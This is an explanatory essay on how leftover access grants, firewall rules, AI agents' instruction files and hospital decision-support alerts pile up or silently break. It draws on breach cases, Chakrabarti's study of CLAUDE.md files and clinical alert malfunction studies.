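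Just before 5 a.m. on May 7, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. By 6:10 a.m. Colonial had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline to keep the malware away from the systems that run it. It began returning the lines to full service on the evening of May 12. Blount paid a $4.4 million ransom. Drivers panic-bought fuel and many gas stations ran out, as a senator recalled in the hearing record of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

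Colonial had other weaknesses besides the leftover profile. Investigators found the employee's password in a batch of leaked passwords, although Carmakal was not certain that the attacker got it there. The attacker might have got in just as easily through a current employee's account with the same password and no passcode. However, this login would have failed if Colonial had removed the profile when it stopped needing it.

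The 2025 theft of tokens from Drift, a chat program for company websites, is a more mixed case. Drift's customers had connected it to other systems, including the Salesforce databases where they keep customer records. Each connection relied on a token, which let Drift in without logging in again. From August 8 until at least August 18, the thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from those databases, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who investigated the theft for Google, found that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts.

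Many of the victims were still using Drift, so the theft as a whole is not an example of leftover access. The marketing-data company LiveRamp, for instance, had to disconnect Drift and plan a replacement, as Caserta wrote in *LiveRamp’s Response to Salesloft’s Drift Security Incident* (2025), so the access it had granted Drift was current.

One victim, the security company SpyCloud, had clearly left unneeded access in place. SpyCloud said it was "previously a customer" of Drift and its owner, Salesloft, but the token still worked until SpyCloud revoked it after hearing of the theft. By then the thieves had potentially reached data in SpyCloud's Salesforce system, though not the systems behind its products. Like the invented company with its former partner, SpyCloud had ended the business relationship without ending the access, which left it exposed to a theft at a supplier it no longer used.

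In Microsoft's account of a Russian intrusion in January 2024, the attackers guessed the password of a "legacy" test account and then took over a "legacy" test application that had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They used that access to create their own applications and read company email. Both descriptions suggest that nobody needed the account or the application any more, but Microsoft (2024) does not say so.

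Microsoft's report helps explain why old access attracts attackers. The test account had no second login step, which Microsoft says its current policies would require if the same team set up the system today. Colonial's old profile also didn't require a passcode as a second step. When an organization tightens its rules for new accounts, older ones can keep the weaker protection they were created with.

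Microsoft later removed 730,000 unused applications, Techzine reported. By April 2025, it had also removed 6.3 million tenants, which are separate customer areas within its cloud, as part of an effort to get rid of "legacy and unused resources". Neither figure comes with a total, so we can't tell what share of Microsoft's applications or tenants had fallen out of use.

### The case for spare access

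Some organizations deliberately give people more access than they normally need. Sinclair and Smith's *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* describes several hospitals and clinics that let every clinician see any patient's data. Staff there had found it too complex to work out in advance who would need which record, and a mistake could be fatal. In a power-grid control room, anyone present could do anything, because in an emergency there would be no time to log in or find someone with the right permission. An oil refinery wrote the password for its control-room door on the door itself, so that anyone could get in to turn things off during a fire.

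Fast-changing work creates a milder version of the same problem. An investment banker who joins a deal on Monday may need its files that afternoon, and the firm could lose the deal if access is delayed. Sinclair and Smith contrast this with a late purchase order in a shop, which does little harm. The right amount of spare access therefore depends on how quickly people need it and what happens if they have to wait.

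Tight grants can also weaken security, because people find ways around them. One medical practitioner told Sinclair and Smith about breaking the rules by pasting patients' images into a PowerPoint file and emailing it to an outside colleague, because there was no other efficient way to get a second opinion. Elsewhere, employees shared passwords or moved data into their own spreadsheets. Once this happens, the official list of grants no longer shows who can see what. Sinclair and Smith rely on anecdotes, which don't establish how common these workarounds are. They acknowledge that solid data are hard to get because people who admit to breaking the rules may suffer for it.

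A compromise is to keep everyday access narrow and let people add to it when necessary. With "break-glass" access, an employee can open a restricted record immediately, but the system logs the event so that someone can question it later. Schneier reports that Johnson was working on such systems, with penalties for abuse, and that Intel already issued "speeding tickets" to employees who broke its access rules. Break-glass suits a doctor who can spare ten seconds to get access better than a control-room operator who can't wait that long.

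Usage statistics are also hard to interpret because organizations sometimes deliberately grant more access than people routinely use. Oso found that over 90 days, workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. In a hospital that lets every clinician open every patient's file, the share would probably be far lower, but the access wouldn't be outdated because the hospital still intends clinicians to have it.

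The need for spare access in emergencies doesn't justify keeping an abandoned VPN profile or a former supplier's token. The promoted clerk who can still write checks is a harder case. The bank may want the clerk's help at busy times, but it also wants to prevent anyone from writing a check and then deleting the record. Someone at the bank has to choose between these goals, and a list of the clerk's permissions doesn't show whether anyone has.

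## Why do organizations add rules faster than they remove them?

People often ask for new rules but rarely ask for old ones to be removed. At the invented company, a technician who responds to complaints will add a rule for the new office and leave the former partner's rule in place.

Removing a rule is also riskier for the person who does it. Suppose the technician finds the partner's rule and suspects that nobody needs it. If the technician deletes it and is right, no one notices, but if the partner is still shipping the last orders, shipments stop and the change log records who deleted the rule. Leaving the rule in place may eventually help a thief, but the technician may have left the organization by then.

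*Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, describes the same imbalance in user complaints. Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues write in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) that, in their experience, administrators often change access settings under heavy time pressure to unblock someone. If a change allows too much access, the mistake often stays hidden until a permission review, a mock attack or a real security incident exposes it.

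### The people who know and the people who can act

*Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 13 people who managed access to buildings, labs or computer files at two universities and three non-profit organizations. The paper distinguishes policy makers, who decide who should have access, from policy implementers, who can change the settings. The implementers' biggest problem was finding out what to change and when. The policy makers knew what they wanted but usually had to ask an implementer what the settings were.

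Six implementers described personnel changes that nobody had told them about. One of them, whom the researchers call Ralf, ran the network of an organization with about 1,200 employees. Ralf tried to disable accounts as soon as he learned that their owners had left. Departments then complained about losing the accounts, because they had planned to let replacements use them.

Ralf also disliked exceptions, partly because it was hard to remember that they existed. He said his memory was the organization's most complete documentation, and his manager wanted him to write down what he knew in case he had an accident. When people wanted access to a folder, Fred, an administrator at one of the universities, sent them to the owner named in the system. He sometimes heard back that the owner had left.

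Administrators who implemented access changes worried about blame, so most kept a record of who had asked for each change, usually the email request. That record protects them when they grant access, but they usually have no such record when they remove a forgotten permission, because nobody asked for the removal.

Organizations can remove access as fast as they grant it if the same record triggers both. One university linked its door-card system to the registrar's records, so people automatically gained access to shared facilities when they joined and lost it when they left. This doesn't help when one employee shares a folder with another for a month, because the registrar has no record of that. Bauer and colleagues found their interviewees through existing contacts and included no for-profit companies or very large organizations, so the study shows how these problems arise but not how common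 they are.

### Fixing a refusal by allowing too much

Even when someone needs new access, administrators often grant more than necessary. A 2017 study by Xu and colleagues, *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, examined cases in which a system had refused a legitimate request. *From Paranoia to Compliance*, by Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, reports that the study covered 486 real cases, some from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, reports that administrators solved 38.1% of the problems by granting too much access, which created a security weakness. People tend to post the problems they can't solve themselves, so the share may be lower for routine requests.

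Xu and colleagues found that many of these mistakes came from trial and error. The software often gave administrators too little information about why it had refused the request, so they loosened one setting after another until the request went through.

*Multiview* includes a simplified example based on a real case. Alice, a student volunteer, needs to read the 2021 applications, but the server lets only staff open the applications folder. An administrator could write a rule for just the 2021 subfolder, but it is easier to give Alice access to the whole folder or to add her to the staff group, which may also let her open unrelated files. Any of these changes would end her complaint.

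Better information prevents many of these mistakes. In the logging study, 32 administrators worked on six real problems. They made 27 fixes that granted too much access when they saw the software's original messages, and one when the messages gave more detail about the refusal. In a test with 20 participants, Shen and colleagues found that 44.0% of unaided fixes were insecure, compared with 2.0% of fixes made with a report listing possible fixes and their effects. In both cases the researchers were testing a tool they had built.

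Permissions like these are wrong from the start, not outdated, but they make access harder to remove later. Once Alice is in the staff group, she may start relying on other files the group can access, and anyone who wants to narrow her access will have to find out which ones.

### What happened to 247,694 instructions

Changes to the rule files of AI agents are much easier to study, because programmers usually keep these files in systems that save every version. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed individual instructions, each a single command such as "run the tests before you finish", through the histories of 1,867 public projects on GitHub. A program matched each instruction with its counterpart in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. Chakrabarti measured an instruction's age in commits (saved changes to the file), not days.

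| What happened to the instruction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the file when the record ended | 122,424 | 49% |
| Disappeared in a wholesale rewrite | 84,233 | 34% |
| Deleted in a smaller change | 40,355 | 16% |
| Moved to another file | 682 | 0.3% |

Excluding wholesale rewrites, which are commits that remove at least 75% of a file's instructions, files gained a net average of 4.7 instructions per commit. The university firewalls also gained more rules than they lost.

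Chakrabarti found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life, rising by an average of 226%. The median increase was only about 19%, so a minority of files that grew enormously account for much of this average. The number of instructions fell in 26.6% of the projects with more than one version. The paper's opening claim, "Agentic prompts almost never stop growing", is therefore too strong, although growth was much more common than shrinkage.

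### A model of forgotten reasons

Chakrabarti argues that instructions accumulate because people forget why they added them. A careful maintainer deletes an instruction only after recalling its purpose and confirming that it is no longer needed. A maintainer who can't recall the purpose keeps the instruction because that is safer.

In the model, the chance that someone still knows the reason shrinks by the same proportion with every commit. The chance of deletion shrinks with it:

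chance of deletion at age a = s × e^(−b × a)

Here a is the instruction's age in commits, b is the rate of forgetting, and e is about 2.718. The number s is the chance that a maintainer who knows the reason finds the instruction unnecessary and deletes it. Chakrabarti estimated b at 0.222 and s at 0.072. At that rate of forgetting, half of the reasons are forgotten after 0.693 / b, or 3.1, commits.

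The share of instructions that survive is the product of the chances of surviving each commit, which are (1 − 0.058) for the first, (1 − 0.046) for the second, and so on.

| Age in commits | Reason still known | Chance of deletion at that commit | Instructions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5.8% | 94% |
| 3 | 51% | 3.7% | 87% |
| 5 | 33% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | 75% |

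The last column levels off at 74.5% because the chance of deletion soon becomes too small to matter. If maintainers add ten instructions per commit, about 7.5 of them are never deleted, so after 100 commits the file holds roughly 750 of the 1,000 instructions added. It keeps growing at the same pace even if the project's needs never change.

If the chance of deletion didn't fall with age, files would eventually stop growing. With a constant 3% chance per commit, which is about the average that Chakrabarti found, an instruction would last 33 commits on average. If maintainers added ten instructions per commit, the file would level off at around 330, because they would then be deleting ten per commit too.

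The 74.5% figure applies only if files are never rewritten wholesale. In the actual files, about half of the instructions were gone by the end of the record. The word "never" is also an extrapolation, since Chakrabarti's main estimate of the decline covers ages of up to 50 commits. If the chance of deletion falls more slowly after that than the formula implies, every instruction could eventually be deleted.

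Chakrabarti could fit the formula to only 430 of the projects. The half-life also varied widely among them, from about 1.2 to 8.4 commits for projects within one standard deviation of the central estimate.

### Why not delete a rule and see what breaks?

Maintainers could test an instruction by removing it and checking whether the agent still behaves correctly. Chakrabarti argues that this test can mislead because two instructions may produce the same behavior. Suppose a file contains both "run the tests before you finish" and "never hand over code that fails its tests". If either is removed, the agent still runs the tests because of the other. Each looks unnecessary when tested alone, but a maintainer who deletes both will get untested code.

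To rule out every such surprise, a maintainer would have to test every combination of instructions. Three instructions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, ten have 1,024, and 39, the number in the median file, have about 550 billion. Agents also don't behave the same way every time, so each combination would need several trials. Someone who knows why an instruction exists can instead check whether that reason still applies.

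For a file of 39 instructions, finding the shortest version that works as well as possible would take 550 billion rounds of testing, but safe deletion can take only 39. A maintainer can remove one instruction, test the agent, and then test the next removal on the file that remains. In the example, the first removal would pass and the second would fail, so one of the two instructions would stay. The resulting file might not be the shortest possible, but it would still do everything the tests check.

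Having a test for everything the instructions protect is harder. A maintainer who doesn't know that an instruction exists for the yearly tax filing won't think to test the filing. So even without the enormous number of combinations, an instruction is hard to delete safely when the reason for it has been forgotten.

### Do old instructions survive because they are good?

Older instructions in the field study were less likely to be deleted, and Chakrabarti inferred from this that maintainers forget. But the study did not measure what maintainers remembered, and the same pattern would appear if they quickly removed bad instructions and kept the good ones.

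A simple calculation shows how similar the two explanations can look. Suppose nobody forgets anything and a quarter of new instructions are bad. At each commit, maintainers delete 23% of the remaining bad instructions and none of the good ones.

| Age in commits | Chance of deletion if people forget reasons | Chance of deletion if a quarter are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
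| 5 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.7% |

Under both explanations, about 75% of the instructions are never removed. Many of these are unnecessary if the first explanation is right, whereas all of them are worth keeping if the second is.

Chakrabarti tested a version of this rival explanation in which instructions vary smoothly in how likely they are to be deleted, but the two-group version was not among the five patterns tested. In the main analysis, the smooth version fitted the data worse than a constant chance of deletion did. In a second analysis, which pooled the projects differently, its fit was much closer to that of forgetting (0.543 against 0.658, where 1 is perfect). In another check, differences between files explained only 4.8% of the decline, but this check did not compare good and bad instructions within a file.

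The best field evidence for forgetting is that an instruction's author was 1.33 times as likely to delete it as other contributors were. Authors also deleted their own instructions 1.16 times as often as neighboring ones by other people, in the same section and commit. If only quality mattered, it shouldn't make a difference who wrote an instruction. Authors may remember their reasons better, as Chakrabarti's theory predicts. But people may also hesitate to delete a colleague's work for fear of blame, even if they know why it is there.

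Chakrabarti also considers whether instructions go out of date. If they did, and maintainers noticed, older instructions should be more likely to be deleted, but they were less likely. This result can't show that old instructions still match intent, because an instruction may well become outdated after everyone has forgotten its purpose. It would then stay in the file for the reason Chakrabarti gives.

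Chakrabarti's figures do not fit another possible explanation, that maintainers spread a fixed amount of time over an ever longer file. The number of deletions would then stay the same as a file grew, and the effect of age remained after Chakrabarti accounted for file size. Files with twice as many instructions tended to have about 67% more deletions but only about 10% more additions. If a single file followed this pattern as it grew, deletions would eventually catch up with additions and the file would stop growing, contrary to the model. The figures may instead reflect differences between projects.

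### The rewrites that the model leaves out

Wholesale rewrites account for 67.2% of all instruction disappearances, and the model excludes them. Chakrabarti stops tracking an instruction when a rewrite removes it, reasoning that nobody judges instructions one by one in such a commit. Lowering the threshold for a rewrite from 75% of a file's instructions to 50% or 25% did not change the main finding, but each version excluded about two thirds or more of the disappearances.

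Some people may maintain their files by rewriting them. A team that plans to rewrite its file every few months has little reason to prune it in between. Its low deletion rate would come from that habit, not from forgetting why rules were added. In 1,018 descriptions that programmers attached to rewrites, they mentioned that the file was too long or needed trimming 5.0% of the time, and never that it had stopped working.

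Rewrites shorten files but don't stop them from growing. In 52 files with a long enough record, the first rewrite cut the median length by 73.1%. These files grew by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and by 4.8% after it. Ten commits after the rewrite, they were still 60.7% shorter than before it. Some of the regrowth came from maintainers restoring old instructions. Rewrites had removed 60% of the instructions they restored, so maintainers had apparently cut some that they still wanted.

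### Written rules in human organizations

Sociologists studied the growth of written rules long before AI agents existed. Chakrabarti borrows their method, which follows each rule from its creation until someone changes or ends it. By his account, Zhou (1993) treated rule change as a random process whose rate depends on the rule's age. Schulz (1998) found that organizations create rules more slowly the more they already have. March, Schulz and Zhou combined this work in *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), which covers how rules begin, change and lapse.

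Schulz's finding suggests that rule-making can slow down even if no rules are removed, perhaps because an organization with many rules already has one for most situations. Chakrabarti saw no such slowdown in agents' rule files, where longer files received slightly more additions. One possible reason is that rule files are easier to add to. A university rule may have to pass a committee, while a programmer can add a line to a rule file in a minute. Firewall rules and access grants are probably closer to rule files in this respect, since one administrator can often add them without a meeting. Most of the rule files are also much newer than a university's rulebook, so a slowdown could still come.

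### Does it help to record the reason?

If people keep unnecessary rules because they have forgotten the reasons for them, writing the reasons down should help people remove those rules. Chakrabarti tested this with language models in place of human maintainers. The experiment used IFEval, a set of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as "use exactly four paragraphs" or "use no commas".

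In each round of Chakrabarti's experiment, one model wrote a response by following a list of instructions, and a program checked the response against two of the hidden requirements. A second model, the maintainer, was then given a vague description of any failures, such as that the number of sentences was wrong. It could add or delete instructions but not reword them, and it had no memory of earlier rounds.

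In one version of the experiment, the maintainer also left its successor a comment on each instruction. The comment recorded the failure that had prompted the instruction, the maintainer's guess about the hidden requirement, what would prove the guess wrong, and which guesses had already failed. The model that wrote the responses did not receive these comments.

| After 51 rounds on 184 tasks | Average number of instructions | Excess size | Requirements met |
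|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Comments with reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

Excess size is the length of the list compared with the original hidden instructions, which averaged 2.2 per task. Recording reasons removed nearly all of the excess without reducing the share of requirements met. More capable maintainers benefited more. In a shorter test, the excess without comments was 67.7% for the weakest of three Claude models and 571.9% for the strongest, and adding comments reduced it more for the strongest.

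However, responses met 85.6% of the requirements with the original instructions, almost twice as many as with the shorter lists. The requirements also never changed, so no instruction became outdated, and the surplus consisted of wrong guesses and duplicates. The experiment shows that reasons help a maintainer clear out its own failed attempts, but it doesn't test whether they help anyone spot a rule that has gone out of date.

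The maintainers without comments also had a more severe memory problem than human administrators, who forget gradually and can search old emails or ask a colleague. The main experiment used one model family and ran once, and the 211.3% figure has a margin of error of about 105 percentage points.

A small test on real rule files gave a more modest result. Chakrabarti took 11 files as they stood before a wholesale rewrite and had a model reconstruct the reason for each instruction from the project's history. A second model then pruned the files, deleting 17.1% of the instructions when it had the reasons and 6.0% when it didn't. Chakrabarti then gave agents 37 programming tasks and checked how well they followed the instructions in the projects' own rewritten files. Agents followed 44.2% of those instructions when working from files pruned with reasons, 37.6% with files pruned without reasons,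 and 37.5% with the rewritten files. The test covered a single round of pruning, and two language models judged the results.

Few programmers record the reasons for their instructions. In the field study, only 0.9% of instructions included a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Files that had ever contained such a phrase were rewritten 33% less often than others of similar size and age, but teams that explain their instructions may also be more careful in other ways.

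What people write also matters. When Chakrabarti let the maintainers write free-form notes instead of filling in set fields, almost all the benefit disappeared. People can also fill a compulsory field with nonsense, as with the "asdf" comments on the campus network. A useful entry for the partner's firewall rule would name the person who asked for it and give its purpose and the condition for removing it, such as "the partner ships our orders; remove when the contract ends".

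Bauer and colleagues suggested that access systems could require a reason before accepting a change. They also proposed building the reason into the rule, much as role-based permissions do. For example, the system would record that John is a student and that students can enter the lab, so his access would end when he graduates. This works only if the recorded reason is the real one. If John got access because he repairs the microscopes, the student rule would lock him out too early.

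A written reason can also go out of date, and nothing prompts anyone to check it. It doesn't remove the fear of blame either, though an administrator who can point to an expired contract has a better defense than one who guessed. Chakrabarti also warns that automatic deletion based on recorded reasons will sometimes remove instructions that are still needed, and recommends having a person approve deletions and exempting safety instructions.

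## What happens when the things a rule refers to change?

A rule can stop working when a code, address or name in it no longer refers to the right thing, even if nobody has edited the rule and the reason for it still holds. The machine reports no error, because the rule is still correctly written.

Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, because their software records every time a rule produces an alert.

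### The thyroid alert at a Boston hospital

Many hospitals use clinical decision support, software that compares patients' records with rules and shows an alert when one matches. One rule at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that often affects the thyroid. If a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year, an alert suggested ordering one.

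*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a rule that identified the drug amiodarone by its internal code, 40. That code changed to 7099 in November 2009, but nobody updated the rule, so it still checked for the old code.

The number of alerts fell slowly, as patients with the old code came off amiodarone and others started under the new one. Patients who were already taking the drug kept code 40 in their records, so the alert still fired for them. Patients who started later had code 7099, but the alert would not have fired for them in their first year anyway. Suppose one patient started the drug in June 2009 and another in January 2010, and neither had a thyroid test. The first would trigger the alert from June 2010, as intended. The second should have triggered it from January 2011 but never did.

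The fault lasted more than three years. In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the hospital's software for a study comparing several vendors' systems and happened to choose this alert as an example. The alert failed to fire for several test patients who should have triggered it. Staff corrected the rule the next day to recognize both codes.

Wright and his colleagues estimated the number of missing alerts from the firing rate before and after the fault. They expected 33,293 alerts during the fault and found 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. The alert can fire several times for the same patient, so fewer than 9,774 patients were affected. The researchers did not report how many of those patients missed a test, and some doctors presumably ordered one without a reminder.

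### How common are these faults?

The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software, through a professional association's mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 said their organization's decision support had malfunctioned at least once, and 18 said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed to a malfunction. Only two were very confident that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident.

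The sample was small and not representative, and officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to reply. The survey also covered every kind of malfunction, including software bugs and mistakes in new rules. It supports the claim that changed codes cause trouble at many hospitals, but it doesn't show what share of rules stop working because of them.

Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, classified 68 malfunctions from 14 US healthcare organizations by cause. In 37 cases the rule had never worked properly, and in 31 it had worked at first and failed later. Ten of the 68 occurred because someone had introduced a new code or term without updating the rule. Another six involved a change in the values a rule had to handle, such as when a hospital began storing patients' weights in kilograms instead of pounds.

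Users reported 37 of the malfunctions, far more than were found in any other way. They were much more likely to report an alert that fired wrongly than one that failed to fire. In one example, a laboratory began recording thyroid results under the code "TSH3" instead of "TSH". An alert that searched for the old code then recommended a thyroid test to patients who had just had one, an error a doctor can easily see. A missing alert, like an unneeded permission, doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Silent failures therefore probably make up a larger share of all malfunctions than they do of the collection, which includes 18.

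### Watching how often each rule fires

A hospital can look for silent failures by tracking how often each alert fires. After the amiodarone discovery, the Boston team graphed all 201 active alerts. One that recommended lead tests for two-year-olds had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011. An estimated 176,708 alerts failed to fire over 850 days.

The cause was an edit to the rule rather than a broken reference. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by accident, and had left their values blank, so no child could meet them. The change log had no entry for the edit, and a graph can show only that something went wrong, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause.

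*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) used the same method at Oregon Health and Science University. One researcher inspected graphs of 226 alerts over a five-year period and picked out 21 with unusual patterns. The team confirmed that four were malfunctions, none of which staff had noticed. Eight of the other patterns had causes other than a malfunction, and the team couldn't explain the remaining nine.

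Two of the four malfunctions were broken references. One alert reminded staff at a blood-cancer clinic to record patients' heights, which they need to calculate the doses of many chemotherapy drugs. It stopped firing in March 2014 because it applied to a department that no longer existed in the software. Departments in that software are used mainly for scheduling and billing, so a department can disappear from it while the clinic keeps running as before.

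The other alert directed doctors who ordered enoxaparin, a blood thinner, to a standard set of orders. It depended on a dummy entry for the drug that its designers had put in the hospital's drug list. In 2015, routine maintenance of the list added the real entry, which didn't trigger the alert. The number of alerts fell from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than ten. Some alerts still appeared because a few doctors had saved the dummy entry among their preferred drugs.

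Kassakian and colleagues then tested whether control charts, a statistical tool from manufacturing, could replace the researcher's visual inspection. A control chart flags counts that are too far from the average to be likely by chance. If an alert fires 100 times in an average month, the standard deviation is about the square root of 100, or 10. The chart flags any month more than three standard deviations from the average, here below 70 or above 130. It also flags smaller, persistent shifts, such as eight months in a row below the average.

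The charts were suitable for 154 of the alerts and flagged 62 of them. These included 18 of the 19 unusual patterns the researcher had found among the 154, a detection rate of 95%. Only 29% of the flags matched one of those patterns. Both figures measure agreement with the researcher rather than success at finding real faults. The team confirmed malfunctions in three of the 62 flagged alerts, could not explain eight, found innocent explanations for seven, and didn't investigate the other 44. If only the confirmed malfunctions count, about one flag in 20 was useful.

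Slow failures like the amiodarone alert's may need a different detection method from sudden ones. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested six statistical models on four alerts with known faults. Five detected the faults in the lead alert and a vaccination alert, but the researchers credit only the sixth with detecting the amiodarone fault. Because all four alerts were already known to be faulty, the test doesn't show how many false alarms each model would raise in daily use.

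Firing counts are also hard to interpret after a major change. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes a hospital that replaced its entire drug database with another company's in May 2019. In its emergency department, the alert rate rose for 64.5% of 296 commonly used drugs. A program that compared the new rates with the old ones could raise many flags without showing which new alerts were mistakes and which were improvements.

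Another way to look for faulty alerts is to measure how often clinicians override them, as *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* does. This can catch an alert that fires for the wrong patients, but not one that has stopped firing, because clinicians then have nothing to override.

### Websites that block the wrong crawlers

Website owners face a similar problem when they try to keep out AI companies' crawlers, programs that download web pages for training models or answering questions. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that names crawlers and lists the pages each should not download. An asterisk in place of a name covers any crawler the file doesn't name.

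404 Media's *Websites are blocking the wrong AI scrapers* (July 2024) reported that hundreds of sites trying to block Anthropic were naming the wrong crawlers, seemingly because their owners had copied outdated instructions. The sites listed "anthropic-ai" and "Claude-Web", which Anthropic no longer used, but not its current crawler, ClaudeBot.

Many sites wrote their lists within a few months. OpenAI published instructions for blocking its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that almost 125,000 sites had rules for it by the end of that month, and 578,000 by November. A site that copied a list that autumn and never updated it would miss every crawler introduced since. Keeping up takes work even for specialists. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) had to combine four sources and check the result by hand to compile a list of 63 AI crawler names.

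The more recent *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined 569 startups' websites in October 2026 and found that 102 (17.9%) named at least one of 14 AI crawlers. GPTBot appeared in 98 files and ClaudeBot in 86.

A missing name in these files isn't necessarily a mistake, because an owner may object to one company and not another. Many entries also don't block anything. For example, 93 files named PerplexityBot, but only three sites blocked any of the three AI search crawlers the study checked, including PerplexityBot. A limited search found no count of retired crawler names from 2025 or 2026, so 404 Media's "hundreds" is the best available figure, but it doesn't show what share of sites had the problem.

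A robots.txt file is a weaker kind of rule than a hospital alert or a firewall rule because it is only a request, which the crawler's operator can choose to ignore. Liu et al. (2025) used websites they controlled to test which AI crawlers comply. Crawlers that ignore the file can still visit a site even if its list is up to date.

This arrangement also let Anthropic fix the problem. After the article appeared, a spokesperson told 404 Media that ClaudeBot would respect existing blocks on the two retired names. Site owners would then get the block they wanted without updating their files. A firewall that matched the old names exactly would have let ClaudeBot through.

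### Who knew about the change?

In each of these cases, the person who changed the label was not the person responsible for the rule.

| Rule | What changed | Who controlled the label | Who controlled the rule | What connected them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid alert in Boston | The code for amiodarone | Staff who maintained the drug codes | Staff who maintained the alerts | Nothing that led to an update |
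| Height alert in Portland | A department's entry in the software | Staff who maintained the departments | Alert analysts | A notice system that people had to keep up by hand |
| Blocks on Anthropic's crawlers | The crawler's name | Anthropic | Each website's owner | Nothing until Anthropic linked the old names to the new crawler |

In hospitals, the pharmacy often controls the list of drugs and the laboratory controls the list of tests, while other staff write the alerts that depend on both. A pharmacist who changes a code may not know that an alert uses it.

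Kassakian and colleagues considered retesting every alert after each change elsewhere in the system, but judged this impractical because changes are so frequent. Keeping an index of which rules use which labels would take less work. Before changing amiodarone's code, the person responsible could look up the code in the index and see that the thyroid alert uses it. In their amiodarone study, Wright and colleagues recommended software that shows how changing a code would affect the rules that depend on it.

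An index works within one organization, but Anthropic can't keep a list of every website that mentions its crawlers. When the owners of the rules are unknown, whoever changes the label is better placed to prevent the fault, by keeping the old label working.

### Codes that keep their meaning

Broken references would be less common if labels never changed and nobody reused them. *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies* describes a shared dictionary of medical codes for research that comes close to this. When a source drops a code, the dictionary's maintainers keep it with an end date. A few coding systems reuse old codes for new purposes, so the maintainers give each meaning its own identifier and dates. If the invented company had never reused its payroll server's address, the leftover rules about that server would have stayed harmless.

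When a code has to change, a link from the old code to the new one can prevent a rule from breaking. SNOMED CT, an international system of medical codes, includes such links. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* describes a program that uses them to suggest a replacement when someone enters a retired code. Links also help with old records. Britain's codes for medicines can change while past prescriptions keep their original codes, which creates the same mix of old and new codes that hid the amiodarone fault. To deal with this, *Harmonizing UK primary care prescription records for research* combined a decade of code lists and matched each drug's old codes to its latest one.

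It may be unwise to follow every link from a retired code to its replacement automatically, because the replacement can have a slightly different meaning. *Microorganisms Linked to Health Care–Associated Infections* explains that in the US system for reporting infections caught in healthcare settings, software flags retired codes with each new release and experts decide how to handle them.

Stable codes don't help when something new gets its own code. The collection of 68 malfunctions includes an alert about monitoring patients on carbamazepine, which listed the codes of the drug's brands and forms. When a new brand, Equetro, came on the market, the hospital added it to the drug list but not to the alert. All the codes in the alert were still correct, but patients on Equetro got no reminders. An analyst discovered the omission after noticing a sudden dip in prescriptions for an older brand.

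### Rules that refer to groups

An alert that referred to "any drug containing carbamazepine" would have covered Equetro from the first day. In *Smashing the strict hierarchy*, Wright, Wright and colleagues call it best practice to refer to classes of drugs, because this makes rules easier to maintain as new drugs appear. The person who writes the rule no longer has to keep a list of drugs, but depends on whoever decides which drugs belong to the class.

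A rule may refer to a group that someone else defines differently. Carvedilol is a beta-blocker, a type of drug often given after a heart attack, but it also has a second effect. Some classification systems allow each drug only one class and put carvedilol in a separate class for drugs with both effects. As a result, an alert said that a patient already taking carvedilol after a heart attack needed a beta-blocker. A doctor accepted the suggestion and prescribed a second beta-blocker. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure fell too low, and the patient had to return to the emergency department. This rule was probably wrong from the start, since the fault lay in how the drugs were grouped and not in a later change.

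A group can also go wrong after years of working properly. One healthcare organization had an alert for smokers who were not taking anything to help them quit. The alert used a group of drugs defined by their ingredients, including varenicline, which at first came only as a tablet for people giving up smoking. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The organization's software automatically added the spray to the group, and the alert stopped firing for smokers who used the spray for dry eyes, even though they were taking nothing to help them quit.

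Neither the rule nor the definition of the group had changed. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) report in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* that one of the researchers found the fault only because they saw an advertisement for the spray on Facebook and thought to check. Counting alerts would probably not have revealed the fault, because few smokers are likely to use the spray.

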